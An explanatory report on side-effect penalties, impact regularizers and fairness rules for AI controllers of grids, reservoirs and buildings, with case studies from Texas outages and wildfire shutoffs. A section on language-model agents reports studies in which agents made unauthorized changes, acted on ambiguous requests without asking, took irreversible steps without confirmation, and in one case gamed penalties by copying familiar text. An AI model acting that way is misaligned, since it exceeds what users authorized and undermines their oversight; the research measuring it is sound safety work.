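Later work has reused parts of these methods. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trained a separate safety agent on SafeLife's side-effect signal, so that what it learned could carry over to new tasks. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) kept the stepwise inaction baseline but penalized only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary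 goals with scores from other models or simple rules. There is still no general definition of low impact, and a review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), called formalizing it "elusive".

Developers of large language models often use a related penalty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains that it keeps a model close to its pretrained version during later reinforcement learning. This limits how far the model's behaviour changes, but it doesn't directly limit the model's effects on the world. A command that deletes a database is short, ordinary text, so the penalty for producing it might be very small.

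## Would an impact regularizer work in a grid or a reservoir?

Probably not as the main safeguard, at least with current methods. Nobody appears to have published a trial of an impact regularizer in a power grid, a building or a reservoir. Learned controllers in these fields penalize harms that engineers have listed. For example, *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent to manage a grid with renewable power and energy storage, using the reward

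r = −(ΔE + λΦ)

ΔE is the energy lost in lines, substations and storage, plus any renewable power that the grid can't accept. Φ penalizes overloaded lines or substations and voltage outside its allowed range, and λ is the weight of that penalty. The formula resembles an impact regularizer, but Φ covers only those two kinds of limit.

Without trials, the best guide is the difficulties with impact regularizers that Lindner and colleagues listed in 2021. Most of them are worse in infrastructure than in a grid world.

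### A full reservoir

Suppose a reservoir holds 95 units of water and has room for 100, and a storm will add 10 more tomorrow. If the gates stay closed, 5 units will spill over the top, where nobody can control the flow. An operator could instead release 5 units through the gates today:

| | Do nothing | Release 5 units today | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored tonight | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Flow into the river today | 0 | 5 | 5 |
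| Stored tomorrow | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Flow into the river tomorrow | 5, uncontrolled | 0 | 5 |

If the baseline is doing nothing and the deviation is the sum of these differences, the release has a deviation of 15 and the spill has none. Suppose the software minimizes an objective that also adds 3 for each unit spilled. The total is then 15 for doing nothing and 15λ for the release, so the software lets the reservoir spill whenever λ is above 1. If the designers forgot to list spills, it lets the reservoir spill at any λ above zero, even though the impact penalty is meant to cover harms they forgot.

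Better measures of deviation help only a little. Relative reachability penalizes only lost options, and the release removes almost none because the reservoir will be full again tomorrow, so the penalty wouldn't discourage the release much, but it wouldn't encourage it either. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses, so if the release saved a riverside field, the software's greater ability to grow crops there would increase the penalty.

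Lindner and colleagues say that impact regularizers can't be used for tasks that need continuous control until researchers solve the open problem of designing a safe baseline for such tasks. At a dam, it isn't even obvious whether inaction means closing the gates, leaving them as they are, or switching off the software so that engineers take over.

Inaction is a better baseline for some grid decisions. An agent that switches lines can often leave a healthy grid alone, and the learned agents in the RL2Grid benchmark did better when a fixed rule made them do so. But inaction works only until the grid fails. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Power Grids* (2022), an agent that does nothing might survive for about 400 steps in a simulator, or about 33 hours at the usual five minutes per step. After that, the baseline is a blackout. A penalty that counts only lost options then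 has almost no effect, because hardly any action could leave fewer options than a blackout. If the penalty also counts gains, preventing the blackout counts as a very large impact.

### The old controller as a baseline

Lindner and colleagues suggest building a baseline from expert knowledge, though they note that this takes time and isn't always possible. In infrastructure, most plants already have one. A dam has a flood manual, and the learned cooling controller that DeepMind and Trane tested could hand control back to Trane's rules. If the manual requires a release of 5 units before the storm, releasing them doesn't deviate from the baseline, but letting the reservoir spill does.

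The drawback is that a penalty for deviating from the old rules also penalizes every improvement on them. At Lake Mendocino, a penalty based on the old manual would have counted as impact all the extra water that forecasts allowed managers to keep. The cooling controller would also have been penalized, because it saved energy by using settings that Trane's rules would not have produced. But if the old rules leave a river dry every August, the software can keep drying it out without penalty.

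A team could reduce this problem by updating the baseline as evidence builds up. It might let the software depart slightly from the old rules, check the results for a few seasons, and then make the new practice the baseline. Managers at Lake Mendocino did roughly this, using forecasts for several years before the US Army Corps of Engineers wrote the practice into the manual. But this approach depends on people checking the results, as they did there, because the penalty alone can't distinguish a good departure from a bad one.

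### Delayed effects

To catch delayed harms, the software predicts what will happen with and without the agent's action, usually assuming that the agent does nothing afterward. At the reservoir, it would predict what happens if the gate opens today and never closes. At 5 units a day, the 105 units would be gone in three weeks, so a sensible one-day release would look like a plan to empty the reservoir. Lindner and colleagues recommend that future methods predict what the agent would really do next, for example by simulating its current policy.

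Uncertainty also grows with every simulated step. Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that this makes such predictions impossible to compute properly in the real world. They give no experiments to support this, only arguments, and the claim seems too strong for a reservoir. Opening a gate hardly affects the weather, so the software can simulate the same storm with and without the release, and much of the forecast error cancels out when it compares the two. If 14 units arrive instead of 10, the river receives 9 units tomorrow without the release and 4 with it, so the difference is still 5.

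This difference doesn't show whether the release was a good idea. If only 2 units arrive, nothing would have spilled anyway, and the release has wasted 5 units of drinking water. Using the table's sum, the deviation is 15, the same as in the storm.

A grid close to its limits is harder to predict because a small change can decide whether a line overloads and disconnects. Lindner and colleagues warn that in such systems, a high penalty weight stops the agent from doing anything, while a low one lets harmful changes through along with harmless ones. A more accurate simulator can make this problem worse because it finds more differences to penalize. Describing the system in less detail helps but increases the risk of leaving out something important.

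### People and harms missing from the state

An impact regularizer needs a list of the things that might change, though not a list of harms. In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) train agents in skills that each change chosen variables. They define a skill's side effects as the expected number of other variables that differ at the end, so a variable that the designers left out is never counted.

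If the reservoir's state includes only storage, gate position and downstream flow, a release causes the same measured deviation whether the riverbank is empty or full of campers. The engineers could add the number of people on the bank, but they would have to think of it first and then find a way to count them. Grid software has the same problem, since it represents customers mostly as megawatts of demand.

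Even a complete state description wouldn't determine which changes matter. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose software loses reward for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more of something harmless. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still permits the toxic reaction. Wastewater plants could have this problem too, because a few kilograms of nitrous oxide would barely affect a penalty on total mass.

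Large changes can also be what people need. Schimpf and Fluri object that current methods don't distinguish good large impacts from bad ones. The load shedding in Texas in 2021 had an enormous impact but prevented a blackout of the whole grid, so an emergency controller that avoided drastic action would have been far more dangerous.

### The cost of computing the penalty

Relative reachability is hard to scale, as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* notes, because it compares every pair of states. A river with ten reservoirs, each with only 20 possible water levels, has about 10 trillion possible states, so it would need about 10²⁶ comparisons.

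Attainable utility preservation needs much less computation, little enough to be practical for the cooling controller. Estimating scores for 30 auxiliary goals across the controller's 100,000 combinations of settings would take 3 million predictions, about three times as many as its ten networks already made.

But the software first has to learn those scores, which is harder. At five minutes a step, the million steps that the SafeLife agent spent on one auxiliary goal would take nine and a half years on a real grid. Old records are a poor substitute because no operator has run a plant to pursue a random goal. Training in a simulator is faster, but the resulting penalty may be wrong for the real plant. Schimpf and Fluri add that if the agent learns on the real system, nothing prevents harm until the learning is complete.

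### Many systems acting at once

A penalty on one system's impact can miss harm that many systems cause together. Suppose a million homes have software that delays 2 kW of car charging until electricity gets cheaper at 9 p.m. Each home's change in demand is too small to matter to the grid, so each penalty is close to zero. Together they add 2,000 MW at the same moment, more than the data-centre demand that disappeared in Virginia in 2024. *GridLearn* (2021), a simulation framework for training building controllers, tests what happens when all the buildings act at once, because this can make demand or voltage swing back and forth.

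Armstrong and Levinstein's plan for deflecting an asteroid with two AIs deliberately used the same gap. A company could close it within its own fleet by comparing what happens when all its devices act with what would happen if none did. It couldn't include a competitor's devices unless the companies shared data. The baseline also becomes unclear. If an upstream dam releases water because the downstream dam has made room for it, the downstream dam's baseline depends on what the upstream dam would have done otherwise.

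### Setting the weight from results

Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the system does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step can take the system straight from doing nothing to causing harm. Conformal decision theory instead adjusts the weight while the system runs. In the method of Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, the weight rises after a violation and falls slightly otherwise:

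new weight = old weight + η × (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the last decision led to a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the violation rate that people have chosen to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. (Lekeufack and colleagues mostly write the rule with the signs reversed, so that a larger number means bolder decisions.)

Suppose the managers of an office building accept that it will be slightly too warm in 5 percent of hours, and set η to 0.2. Each violation raises the weight by 0.19, and each hour without one lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level when there are 19 good hours for every bad one, which is a violation rate of 5 percent. Adding up the changes over T hours gives

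violation rate = α + (final weight − starting weight) / (ηT)

If a high enough weight stops the violations, the weight can't keep rising, and the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. For instance, if the weight starts at 0 and violations stop once it reaches 2, the building will have fewer than 11 bad hours beyond the 5 percent, however long the software runs. This limit holds even if the weather forecasts are useless, a big advantage over a chance constraint that relies on a model's probabilities.

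The evidence so far comes from simulations. In one, a robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from real video, and aimed to stay at least two metres from the nearest person on average. The robot never reached its destination when the weight was fixed at a high value, and it collided with someone when the weight was zero. With an adjustable weight, it arrived without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds, except when the weight adapted too slowly. In the successful runs it still came within 1.3 metres of someone, because the target applied only to the average. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) applies the theory to several agents without a central controller. In 2026, Overman and Bayati combined the theory with a penalty based on attainable utility preservation.

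The guarantee holds only if some setting of the weight is safe. If the chillers can't cool the office in a heat wave even at full power, no weight will prevent violations. In the full reservoir, penalizing departures from inaction more heavily would make a spill more likely.

Someone also has to measure the violations. If a wastewater plant has no nitrous oxide sensor, the software records every hour as free of violations and keeps lowering the penalty's weight. The method can therefore tune a general penalty only in response to harms that people have already listed and can observe, which removes much of the reason for using an impact regularizer.

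Hours without a violation can also build up as credit against later violations. After 1,000 such hours in a mild winter, the weight is 10 lower, and it then takes 53 violations to bring it back up, which could all come in the first hot week of summer. Engineers can prevent this by not letting the weight fall below zero.

A long-run rate is reasonable for minor discomfort, because an office that is a degree too warm for one hour in 20 does little lasting harm, and the software gets thousands of hours to learn from. It is not reasonable for dam failures. If people accepted one failure in 10,000 years, the software would lower the weight year after year and raise it only after the dam had failed. That could bring the average back to the accepted rate over the following centuries, but it would not undo the harm to people downstream.

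### Limits, questions and feedback

One alternative is constrained reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to keep each listed harm under a limit. Lindner and colleagues note that a weight on impact can be read as implying such a limit, so the two approaches are closely related. Outsiders can understand an explicit limit more easily than a weight of 0.1 on lost reachability, but agents trained with explicit limits in the RL2Grid tests often broke them.

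The software could also ask people about effects it is unsure of. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a cautious planner that asks about a few features, chosen to minimize regret, which is how much worse its plan could turn out than the best plan people would have allowed. A reservoir planner might not know whether it is allowed to flood a footpath, lower the water at a marina or cover a gravel bank. If only permission to flood the footpath would make a much better plan possible, it should ask about the footpath.

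Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward. This seems the most promising use of impact regularizers in infrastructure. An operator asked about the 5-unit release would approve it immediately, so a badly chosen baseline would cause a minute's delay instead of a flood. But if the baseline is inaction and the software plans to do nothing, the penalty is zero, so the operator gets no question about the coming spill. The method is also too slow for some emergencies, such as the one in Texas, where operators had only minutes to act.

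Software can also learn from people's reactions to its actions. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that such feedback is expensive to collect and may be biased or late. The people who complain about a hot building may not be the ones in the hottest rooms, and a fall in fish numbers may appear years after the release that caused it. People and software may also describe the same situation in different terms. A resident might report that the river smells, while the controller receives only oxygen and ammonium readings. Saisubramanian and colleagues find that existing methods for avoiding side effects generally target harms that are significant but not safety-critical.

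### Side-effect training for language-model agents

Most of the recent experiments on side effects involve language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. This work is relevant to grids because California's grid operator already uses such agents to help review outage requests. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. For each task, the benchmark lists the changes the user has authorized and counts any other change as a side effect. This avoids listing harms, but someone must list every change the agent is allowed to make.

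The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without asking 38.8 percent of the time, despite instructions to ask. Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when a task involved linked records, such as a series of meetings. Their rate also ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 percent among models with similar success rates, so an operator can't judge an agent's side effects from how often it completes its task.

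Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tried to reduce such errors by penalizing each harmful step while still rewarding the final result. A fixed rule checked every command for known dangers, such as deleting files or a database. When a small model was tested on computer tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Its productive actions rose from about 4 to 13, so the drop didn't come from doing less. The model completed only 12 percent of the tasks without the penalty and 10 percent with it, so the experiment doesn't show how the method affects a capable agent.

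When Li and Shi trained with a penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run. An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing, so without a reward it learns to do nothing. Li and Shi therefore recommend keeping the reward for the result and adding a smaller reward for the correct alternative to each forbidden action. Penalties can also outweigh a reward that is still present. In *RLNVR* (2025), a language model penalized for several faults at once, such as repetition and empty responses, learned to copy familiar text because that was the safest choice. The team had to cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent. Thirty auxiliary goals in a reservoir controller could cause a similar problem if nobody checked their combined penalty against the value of the water.

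Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, labelled each tool by whether it only reads data, makes changes that people can correct later, or does something nobody can undo, such as sending an email or paying for an order. They trained small models on examples of correct behaviour, including asking for confirmation before any irreversible step. On familiar office tools, one model's success rate rose from 53 to 99 percent. Before training, it took 94 irreversible steps without confirmation in 498 tasks, and afterwards it took none.

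This caution did not carry over well to new tools. In an online shop new to the model, training on a cleaned-up set of examples raised its success rate from 74 to 83 percent, but unconfirmed irreversible steps rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. When the effect labels were added to the tools' descriptions and some tools were renamed in training, the count was 19, a drop that could be chance. Further training on examples of mistakes didn't improve overall results. One version took only 5 unconfirmed steps in the shop but completed far fewer tasks.

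Grid and dam operators could label commands in the same way, and require confirmation before any that would disconnect customers or release water. They would need to test the agent on every type of command it could issue, since good behaviour with one set of tools is weak evidence that it will behave well with another. Some labels would also have to change with conditions, because opening a gate slightly might be routine on a dry day but dangerous when the river below is high.

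## Should a harm be priced, forbidden or referred to a person?

Engineers can put a penalty on a harm, set a hard limit on it, or have the software ask a person before it acts. The choice is only partly technical, because it also depends on whether money can make up for the harm and who has the right to decide that. Many systems combine the three methods. On the Texas grid, for instance, power flows may exceed a line's limit when staying within it would cost more than a set price, which a public commission approves. The methods can also conflict, and people disagree about which should then take priority.

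### The case for a price

Supporters of pricing point out that every decision about a harm implies a price, as the cooling plant's water cap did. Suppose one utility spends $1 million to prevent 10 MWh of outages, while its neighbour turns down a $50,000 repair that would prevent the same amount. The first utility pays $100,000 per MWh, while the second refuses to pay $5,000. The $1 million would prevent 200 MWh if it were spent on repairs like the one the neighbour turned down. An explicit price makes such inconsistencies visible and gives the public a figure to debate.

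*The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) traces this approach to the utilitarian philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill and notes that energy models commonly use it as their core principle. It also repeats the standard criticism that maximizing the total can sacrifice the weak for the majority.

The most serious objection to pricing a harm is that the price is usually based on willingness to pay, which depends on income. A household with $20 left for the week can't offer more than $20 to keep an oxygen machine running. Researchers can instead ask how much money people would accept to go without power, a distinction that Reckon, a consultancy, drew in a study for the British energy regulator on the cost of outages. Income doesn't cap that amount, but a poor household may still accept less than a rich one because $50 matters more to it.

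Another reply is to use the same value for everyone. Britain does this, although Electricity North West's *VoLL phase 3 report* notes that the real value varies with income and between town and country. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Counting the cost* instead recommends a range of values that depends on the timing, length and place of the outage and on who loses power. *How detailed value of lost load data impact power system reliability decisions*, by Ovaere, Heylen and colleagues, describes the choice between one value and detailed ones as a tradeoff between efficiency and equity. A single value is less accurate, but unlike detailed values it doesn't rank poorer places lower.

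A utility could also give extra weight to the losses of customers it wants to protect. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023) tested this in *Fairly Extreme* on a small simulated grid with ten customer groups. Doubling the weight of two groups reduced their share of the total loss from 16 to 10 percent. But the cuts moved to other groups, and the overall distribution stayed about as unequal as before.

A flat price is poorly suited to long outages. According to Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025), the value of lost load is based on survey answers about fairly short outages and misses harms that arise only in longer ones. A house may take most of a day to become dangerously cold, so the twentieth hour without heat can do far more harm than the second. A price that rises as the outage goes on would fix this in principle, but the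 usual surveys don't provide the evidence needed to set it.

### The case for a floor

Supporters of floors argue that nobody should lose drinking water or the power for a ventilator to lower other people's bills, however many people would benefit. A floor also protects people with no money as much as it protects everyone else.

*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that 231 of 1,174 nursing homes lost power or water during the 2021 Texas outages. The loss was associated with a mortality rate 0.13 percentage points higher (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.23). The money saved by not building a more robust grid could not reverse any deaths the outages caused.

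But floors can conflict. Texas water treatment plants stopped pumping water when they lost power, and *Boil water notices as health-risk communication* counts 1,105 boil-water notices in five days, covering about 14.5 million people. A floor for drinking water therefore requires a floor for electricity at the pumps, and each circuit a utility protects leaves fewer circuits to share the power cuts.

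Floors can also protect people they weren't meant to, such as a hospital's neighbours, who keep their power because they share its circuit. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, told E&E News in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* that these neighbours are "essentially freeloading" and that circuits without critical customers tend to have more low-income residents. Protecting hospital patients this way can therefore shift blackouts to low-income residents.

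The best reply is to make floors narrower and rank them in advance. For example, a battery for a ventilator protects the patient without keeping the whole street connected. If no plan can meet the floors, planners learn that the system needs more capacity, whereas a penalty would let the software keep producing plans that leave someone below a floor.

### The case for asking people

Someone has to choose the price or the floor, and supporters of referral argue that software engineers have no mandate to do so. Voters can remove officials who choose badly, and residents know things about their own needs that no model includes. Researchers often take this view of their own results. Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2024), in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, leave policymakers to decide how much extra loss to accept in return for less inequality. *Fair Aggregation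 in Virtual Power Plants* (2026), on software that pools many small energy devices, advises regulators against using one fairness rule everywhere.

People are slow to decide, however. The operators in Texas in 2021 had only minutes to act, too little time to hold a public meeting. Reviewers also get used to approving plans, and someone who receives fifty a day, nearly all of them fine, will probably stop reading them closely.

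Both problems shrink if people set a rule instead of deciding each case, as the local authority in Rennes does for its wastewater software. A city could decide in spring how to share power during a summer shortage. For decisions that can wait a few hours, software can offer several plans, as the GridOptions tool does, so that the operator has to choose one instead of just clicking "approve".

Referring a harm to people still leaves open which people to ask. If three towns vote on which of them has the next blackout, two can choose the third every time.

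### Four ways to share a shortage

Three hypothetical towns, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each use 10 MW. A power line is overloaded, and cuts to the towns' power must reduce its load by 4 MW for an hour. Cutting 1 MW in Ash reduces the load by 1 MW, but cutting 1 MW in Birch or Cedar reduces it by only 0.5 MW, because half of their power arrives by another route.

Let uᵢ be the power cut in town i, dᵢ its demand and n the number of towns. The main rules are:

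- **Least total harm.** Minimize Σ uᵢ.
- **Least harm to the worst-off.** Minimize the largest uᵢ/dᵢ. A stricter version called leximin, the subject of *Fairly Wired* (2025), then does the same for the second worst-off, and so on.
- **A limit on inequality.** Minimize Σ uᵢ while keeping the Gini index at or below a limit, an approach that *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) adapts to power cuts. In the version that Sundar and colleagues use, G = Σ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / ((n − 1) Σ uᵢ), where the upper sum counts each pair of towns once. G is 0 if every town loses the same amount and 1 if one town bears the whole loss.
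- **Rotation.** Minimize Σ (1 + wSᵢ)uᵢ, where Sᵢ is what town i has already lost and w is a weight. The more a town has lost before, the more it costs the software to cut it again.

The table shows the result after three such shortages, with a Gini limit of 0.5 and w = 0.5. The last column is the price of fairness, or how much the total loss exceeds the smallest possible total.

| Rule | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Total (MWh) | Price of fairness |
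|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | – |
| Limit on inequality | 9.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 14.4 | 20% |
| Least harm to the worst-off | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 50% |
| Rotation | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 67% |

Rotation cuts the most power on average because an 8 MW cut in Birch or Cedar has the same effect as a 4 MW cut in Ash. But under rotation each town keeps all its power in two shortages out of three, while equal cuts affect every town in every shortage. Residents might reasonably prefer either method.

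The period over which a limit applies also matters. Each turn of the rotation has a Gini index of 1, the worst possible, so a limit applied to each shortage separately would forbid the rotation. Over all three shortages, the index is only 0.2.

Setting a minimum supply for a town changes the answer again. If Ash must keep 9 MW because it has a hospital, it loses 1 MW in each shortage and the other two towns lose a combined 6 MW. If all three towns must keep 9 MW, the cuts can take only 2 MW off the line, which is not enough, so no plan works.

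Equality can also be a bad goal in itself. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) compares an allocation that gives two people 1 and 10 with one that gives them 1 and 1. A strict egalitarian prefers the second, although nobody is better off under it.

### Who lost power in Texas

The Texas outages of February 2021 show how unevenly a large power shortage can affect people. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah et al., 2023) provides the best statewide evidence, from satellite images of lights at night before and during the storm. About 33 percent of people lost power in the areas with the most minority residents, compared with 18 to 19 percent in predominantly white areas. The University of Massachusetts Amherst had announced an early estimate of a much larger gap, 47 percent compared with 11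 percent.

Income had a less obvious effect. In every income group, between 22 and 24 percent of people lost power. Shah et al. found that the odds of an outage rose by about 8 percent for every extra $10,000 of household income after adjusting for race, county and other factors, and that well-off minority areas fared worst.

Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) agree about race but not income. In *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, they used mobile phone activity in Harris County, which includes Houston, and found longer and more extensive outages in both minority and low-income areas.

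Both measures have flaws. The satellite passed once a night, and clouds hid a fifth of the image on all four nights. Phone activity falls when the power goes out, but also when people leave home or can't charge their phones, so it may partly reflect hardship instead of outages. The two studies also cover different areas, and a pattern in Houston may not hold statewide.

Shah et al. cite a survey that found a smaller racial gap, in which 72 percent of Black and Latino respondents lost power, compared with 66 percent of white respondents. *Assessing power disruption distribution, social vulnerabilities, and energy security in Texas counties* studied the years before the storm and found no significant link between social vulnerability and how often disturbances occurred. But it compared whole counties, some with millions of residents, so averaging could easily hide differences between neighbourhoods.

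The racial gap in 2021 therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain and its cause is unknown. Silverstein's explanation can account for only part of it. Having a hospital, police station or other critical facility reduced an area's chance of an outage by about 16 percent. Shah et al. consider that too little to explain the gap.

### The cost of sharing wildfire shutoffs

Power lines can start wildfires, so utilities in dry regions turn some of them off in dangerous weather. Utilities typically disconnect every line above a fixed risk threshold. Researchers have tested whether a conventional optimizer could choose which lines to turn off and share the outages more fairly.

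*Sharing the Load* (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022) simulated ten days of high fire risk in June 2021 on a test grid placed in the southwestern United States. For each day, the program first found a plan without considering fairness, then looked for a fairer one that raised the fire risk by no more than 5 percent.

| Rule | Demand not served | Fire risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 13.7% | 92.8% |
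| Past cuts count against new ones | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smallest gap between the most and least affected places | 43.7% | 92.5% |

The second rule works much like the rotation formula, except that older cuts gradually count for less. It spread the outages far more evenly but increased lost demand by one percentage point. The third rule performed very badly. Kody and colleagues suspect that the program closed the gap by cutting power to places that could have kept it, just as an egalitarian would choose 1 and 1 over 1 and 10. The rule gave more sensible results with a larger weight on the total loss.

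Strict equality is often impossible. Sundar and colleagues tested 9,765 combinations of five broken lines on their small grid, and only 634 allowed every group of customers to lose the same amount. Putting the worst-off first was always possible, but it raised the total loss to as much as 11 times the minimum.

Pollack and colleagues studied a longer-term remedy, burying lines so that they can stay on in fire weather. They used a synthetic model of the Texas grid, five days of fire risk and a budget of $1 billion, enough to bury about 143 miles. Indigenous Texans had the worst outages of any racial group:

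| Plan | Power lost by all Texans | Power lost by Indigenous Texans |
|---|---|---|
| No lines buried | 1.22% | 2.52% |
| Least total harm | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| 40 percent quota for disadvantaged areas (four versions) | 0.35–0.45% | 0.88–1.41% |
| Least harm to the worst-off group (five versions) | 0.41–0.53% | 0.75–0.79% |

The quotas are modelled on Justice40, a federal policy under which 40 percent of the benefits of certain investments were to go to disadvantaged communities. Three of the four versions left Indigenous Texans worse off than a plan that ignored fairness. One reason is that the official indices rate whole neighbourhoods. Indigenous people make up under 5 percent of residents even where they are most numerous, so the neighbourhood average barely reflects their circumstances. The quotas also probably steered money to lines that were expensive to bury or served few people.

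Protecting the worst-off group directly worked, but other Texans lost more electricity as a result. Indigenous people make up less than 1 percent of Texans. If they use 1 percent of the electricity, even the plan with the smallest tradeoff of the five makes other Texans lose about 45 MWh more for every 1 MWh it spares Indigenous Texans. The amounts are small for everyone, and burying lines helped Indigenous Texans far more than the choice of rule did.

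*Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on local grids, reports that the price of fairness usually falls on the network company, and sometimes on customers in well-connected places who give up some of their own solar output. The review also criticizes how few studies measure that price.

### Fair shares of water

Water researchers have run into the same disagreement over definitions. *Towards Fairness-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022), a survey, describes one model that uses the Gini index to compare farming, industry and households. Other studies it covers call a division fair if people who already use more water receive more. Geography also limits how a rule can divide water, since water doesn't flow uphill. One condition in *Fair allocation of riparian water rights* (2024) is that extra inflow at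 one point on a river should not change what users upstream receive.

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, offer a way to share water among farms when nobody can reliably compare how much each one benefits. If farm i receives xᵢ units of water, gains qᵢ from each and holds cᵢ shares in the supply, the planner maximizes the product

Π (qᵢxᵢ)^cᵢ

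The solution gives each farm a part of the water equal to its part of the shares. Suppose two farms hold equal shares in 90 units, and farm A earns $2 per unit while farm B earns $1:

| Rule | Water for A | Water for B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 90 | 0 | $180 | $0 |
| Best for the worst-off | 30 | 60 | $60 | $60 |
| Largest product | 45 | 45 | $90 | $45 |

If the price of A's crop doubled, the product would double for every possible division, so the best division would stay the same. The planner therefore doesn't need to know what either farm earns, and neither farm can gain by exaggerating its earnings. Many places already divide irrigation water in proportion to rights. But the rule accepts existing rights, however unfair they are.

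### What the dispute is about

The three camps disagree partly over which harms anyone can compare. Shilov and colleagues show that, under some basic conditions, adding up losses makes sense if a planner can compare the size of one person's loss with another's. Putting the worst-off first requires only a ranking of who is worse off. In their traffic example, 80 commuters share the last stretch of a journey, and half of them have already travelled a long way. If the planner only adds up delays, it makes no difference who takes the slow road. A planner who also considers how long each person has been travelling may give the fast road to the long-distance commuters.

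Supporters of pricing trust comparisons of gains and losses. Supporters of forbidding some harms care more about how badly off a person ends up, and they doubt that many small savings can outweigh one disaster. Supporters of referral doubt that a designer is able or entitled to make either comparison for other people. Evidence would not settle all of these disagreements. Two people could accept every number in the Texas wildfire study and still disagree about whether 45 MWh is too much to give up for 1 MWh.

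Better data would settle other parts of the question. If researchers measured how quickly harm grows during an outage, supporters of pricing could set a rising price, which might lead to nearly the same decisions as a floor. Utilities could find out which circuits serve people who depend on medical equipment, and whether home batteries would protect them more cheaply. Tests on real grids would show whether making shutoffs fairer means serving one percentage point less of demand or thirty. The disagreement over income in Texas persists mainly because researchers lack detailed outage records. Lee and colleagues searched public sources and asked the power company for them, without success, so they relied on mobile phone data.

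## How do operators check for harmful side effects?

Operators mainly check whether a tool predicts accurately and keeps equipment within its limits. Grid operators have published very little about whether people ended up hotter, sicker or more often without power. Operators rely on a person to approve the tool's advice on the riskiest decisions, and experiments in other fields suggest that this person will miss some of the tool's mistakes.

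No rule sets the order of the checks, but a cautious operator tests a new tool first on past data, then in simulation, and then alongside the old system without letting it affect operations. The tool may then make recommendations for a person to approve, and finally control part of the operation directly within narrow limits.

### Tests on past data

A test on past data compares a tool's output with what really happened. It is inexpensive, harms nobody and is good at finding ordinary forecasting errors. In a talk at Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, Dziho demonstrated two small models (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One predicted the Texas grid's hourly demand with an average error of 480 MW, without data on weather or holidays. The other labelled points on a test grid as normal or at risk of abnormal voltage. It labelled 38 of 45 points correctly but missed 5 of the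 21 at risk.

Accuracy is a poor measure of safety when few points are at risk. On a grid with 10,000 points, 100 of them at risk, a model with the same error rates would find 76 of the at-risk points and miss 24. It would also raise about 825 false alarms, so only one alarm in 12 would be real. This model would label 91.5 percent of the points correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would score 99 percent despite missing every point at risk.

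Past data can't show what would have happened if a tool had made the decisions. If a dam released 5 units of water before a storm, the records don't show what a release of 3 would have done downstream. They also leave out any harm that nobody measured. Existing measurements may be hard to use too. ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and difficult to access.

A tool can also pass the test and still be unsafe to run. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that forecast the power flowing between PJM and neighbouring grids. It did exceptionally well in some tests, but PJM dropped it because volunteers had built it and nobody had time to maintain it. That was probably the right decision, because a model gets worse as conditions diverge from its training data. In spring 2020,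 for example, pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4 percent.

### Simulation and digital twins

Operators can use a simulation to check whether a plan would overload a power line or make a tank overflow, even in situations that the records don't contain, such as two line failures on the hottest day of the year. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant or grid that engineers keep up to date with its data.

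Load shedding shows the limits of such tests. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM told a utility, American Electric Power, to cut off customers before anything else failed, because it feared that outages would spread. PJM's tools and procedures are designed for one possible failure and one overloaded part of the grid at a time, but this case involved 16 transmission outages, 10 possible further failures and several limits. A later research paper proposed a better method, in which an optimizer calculates how much demand to cut and a machine-learning algorithm suggests alternative local circuits to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but PJM's staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a utility.

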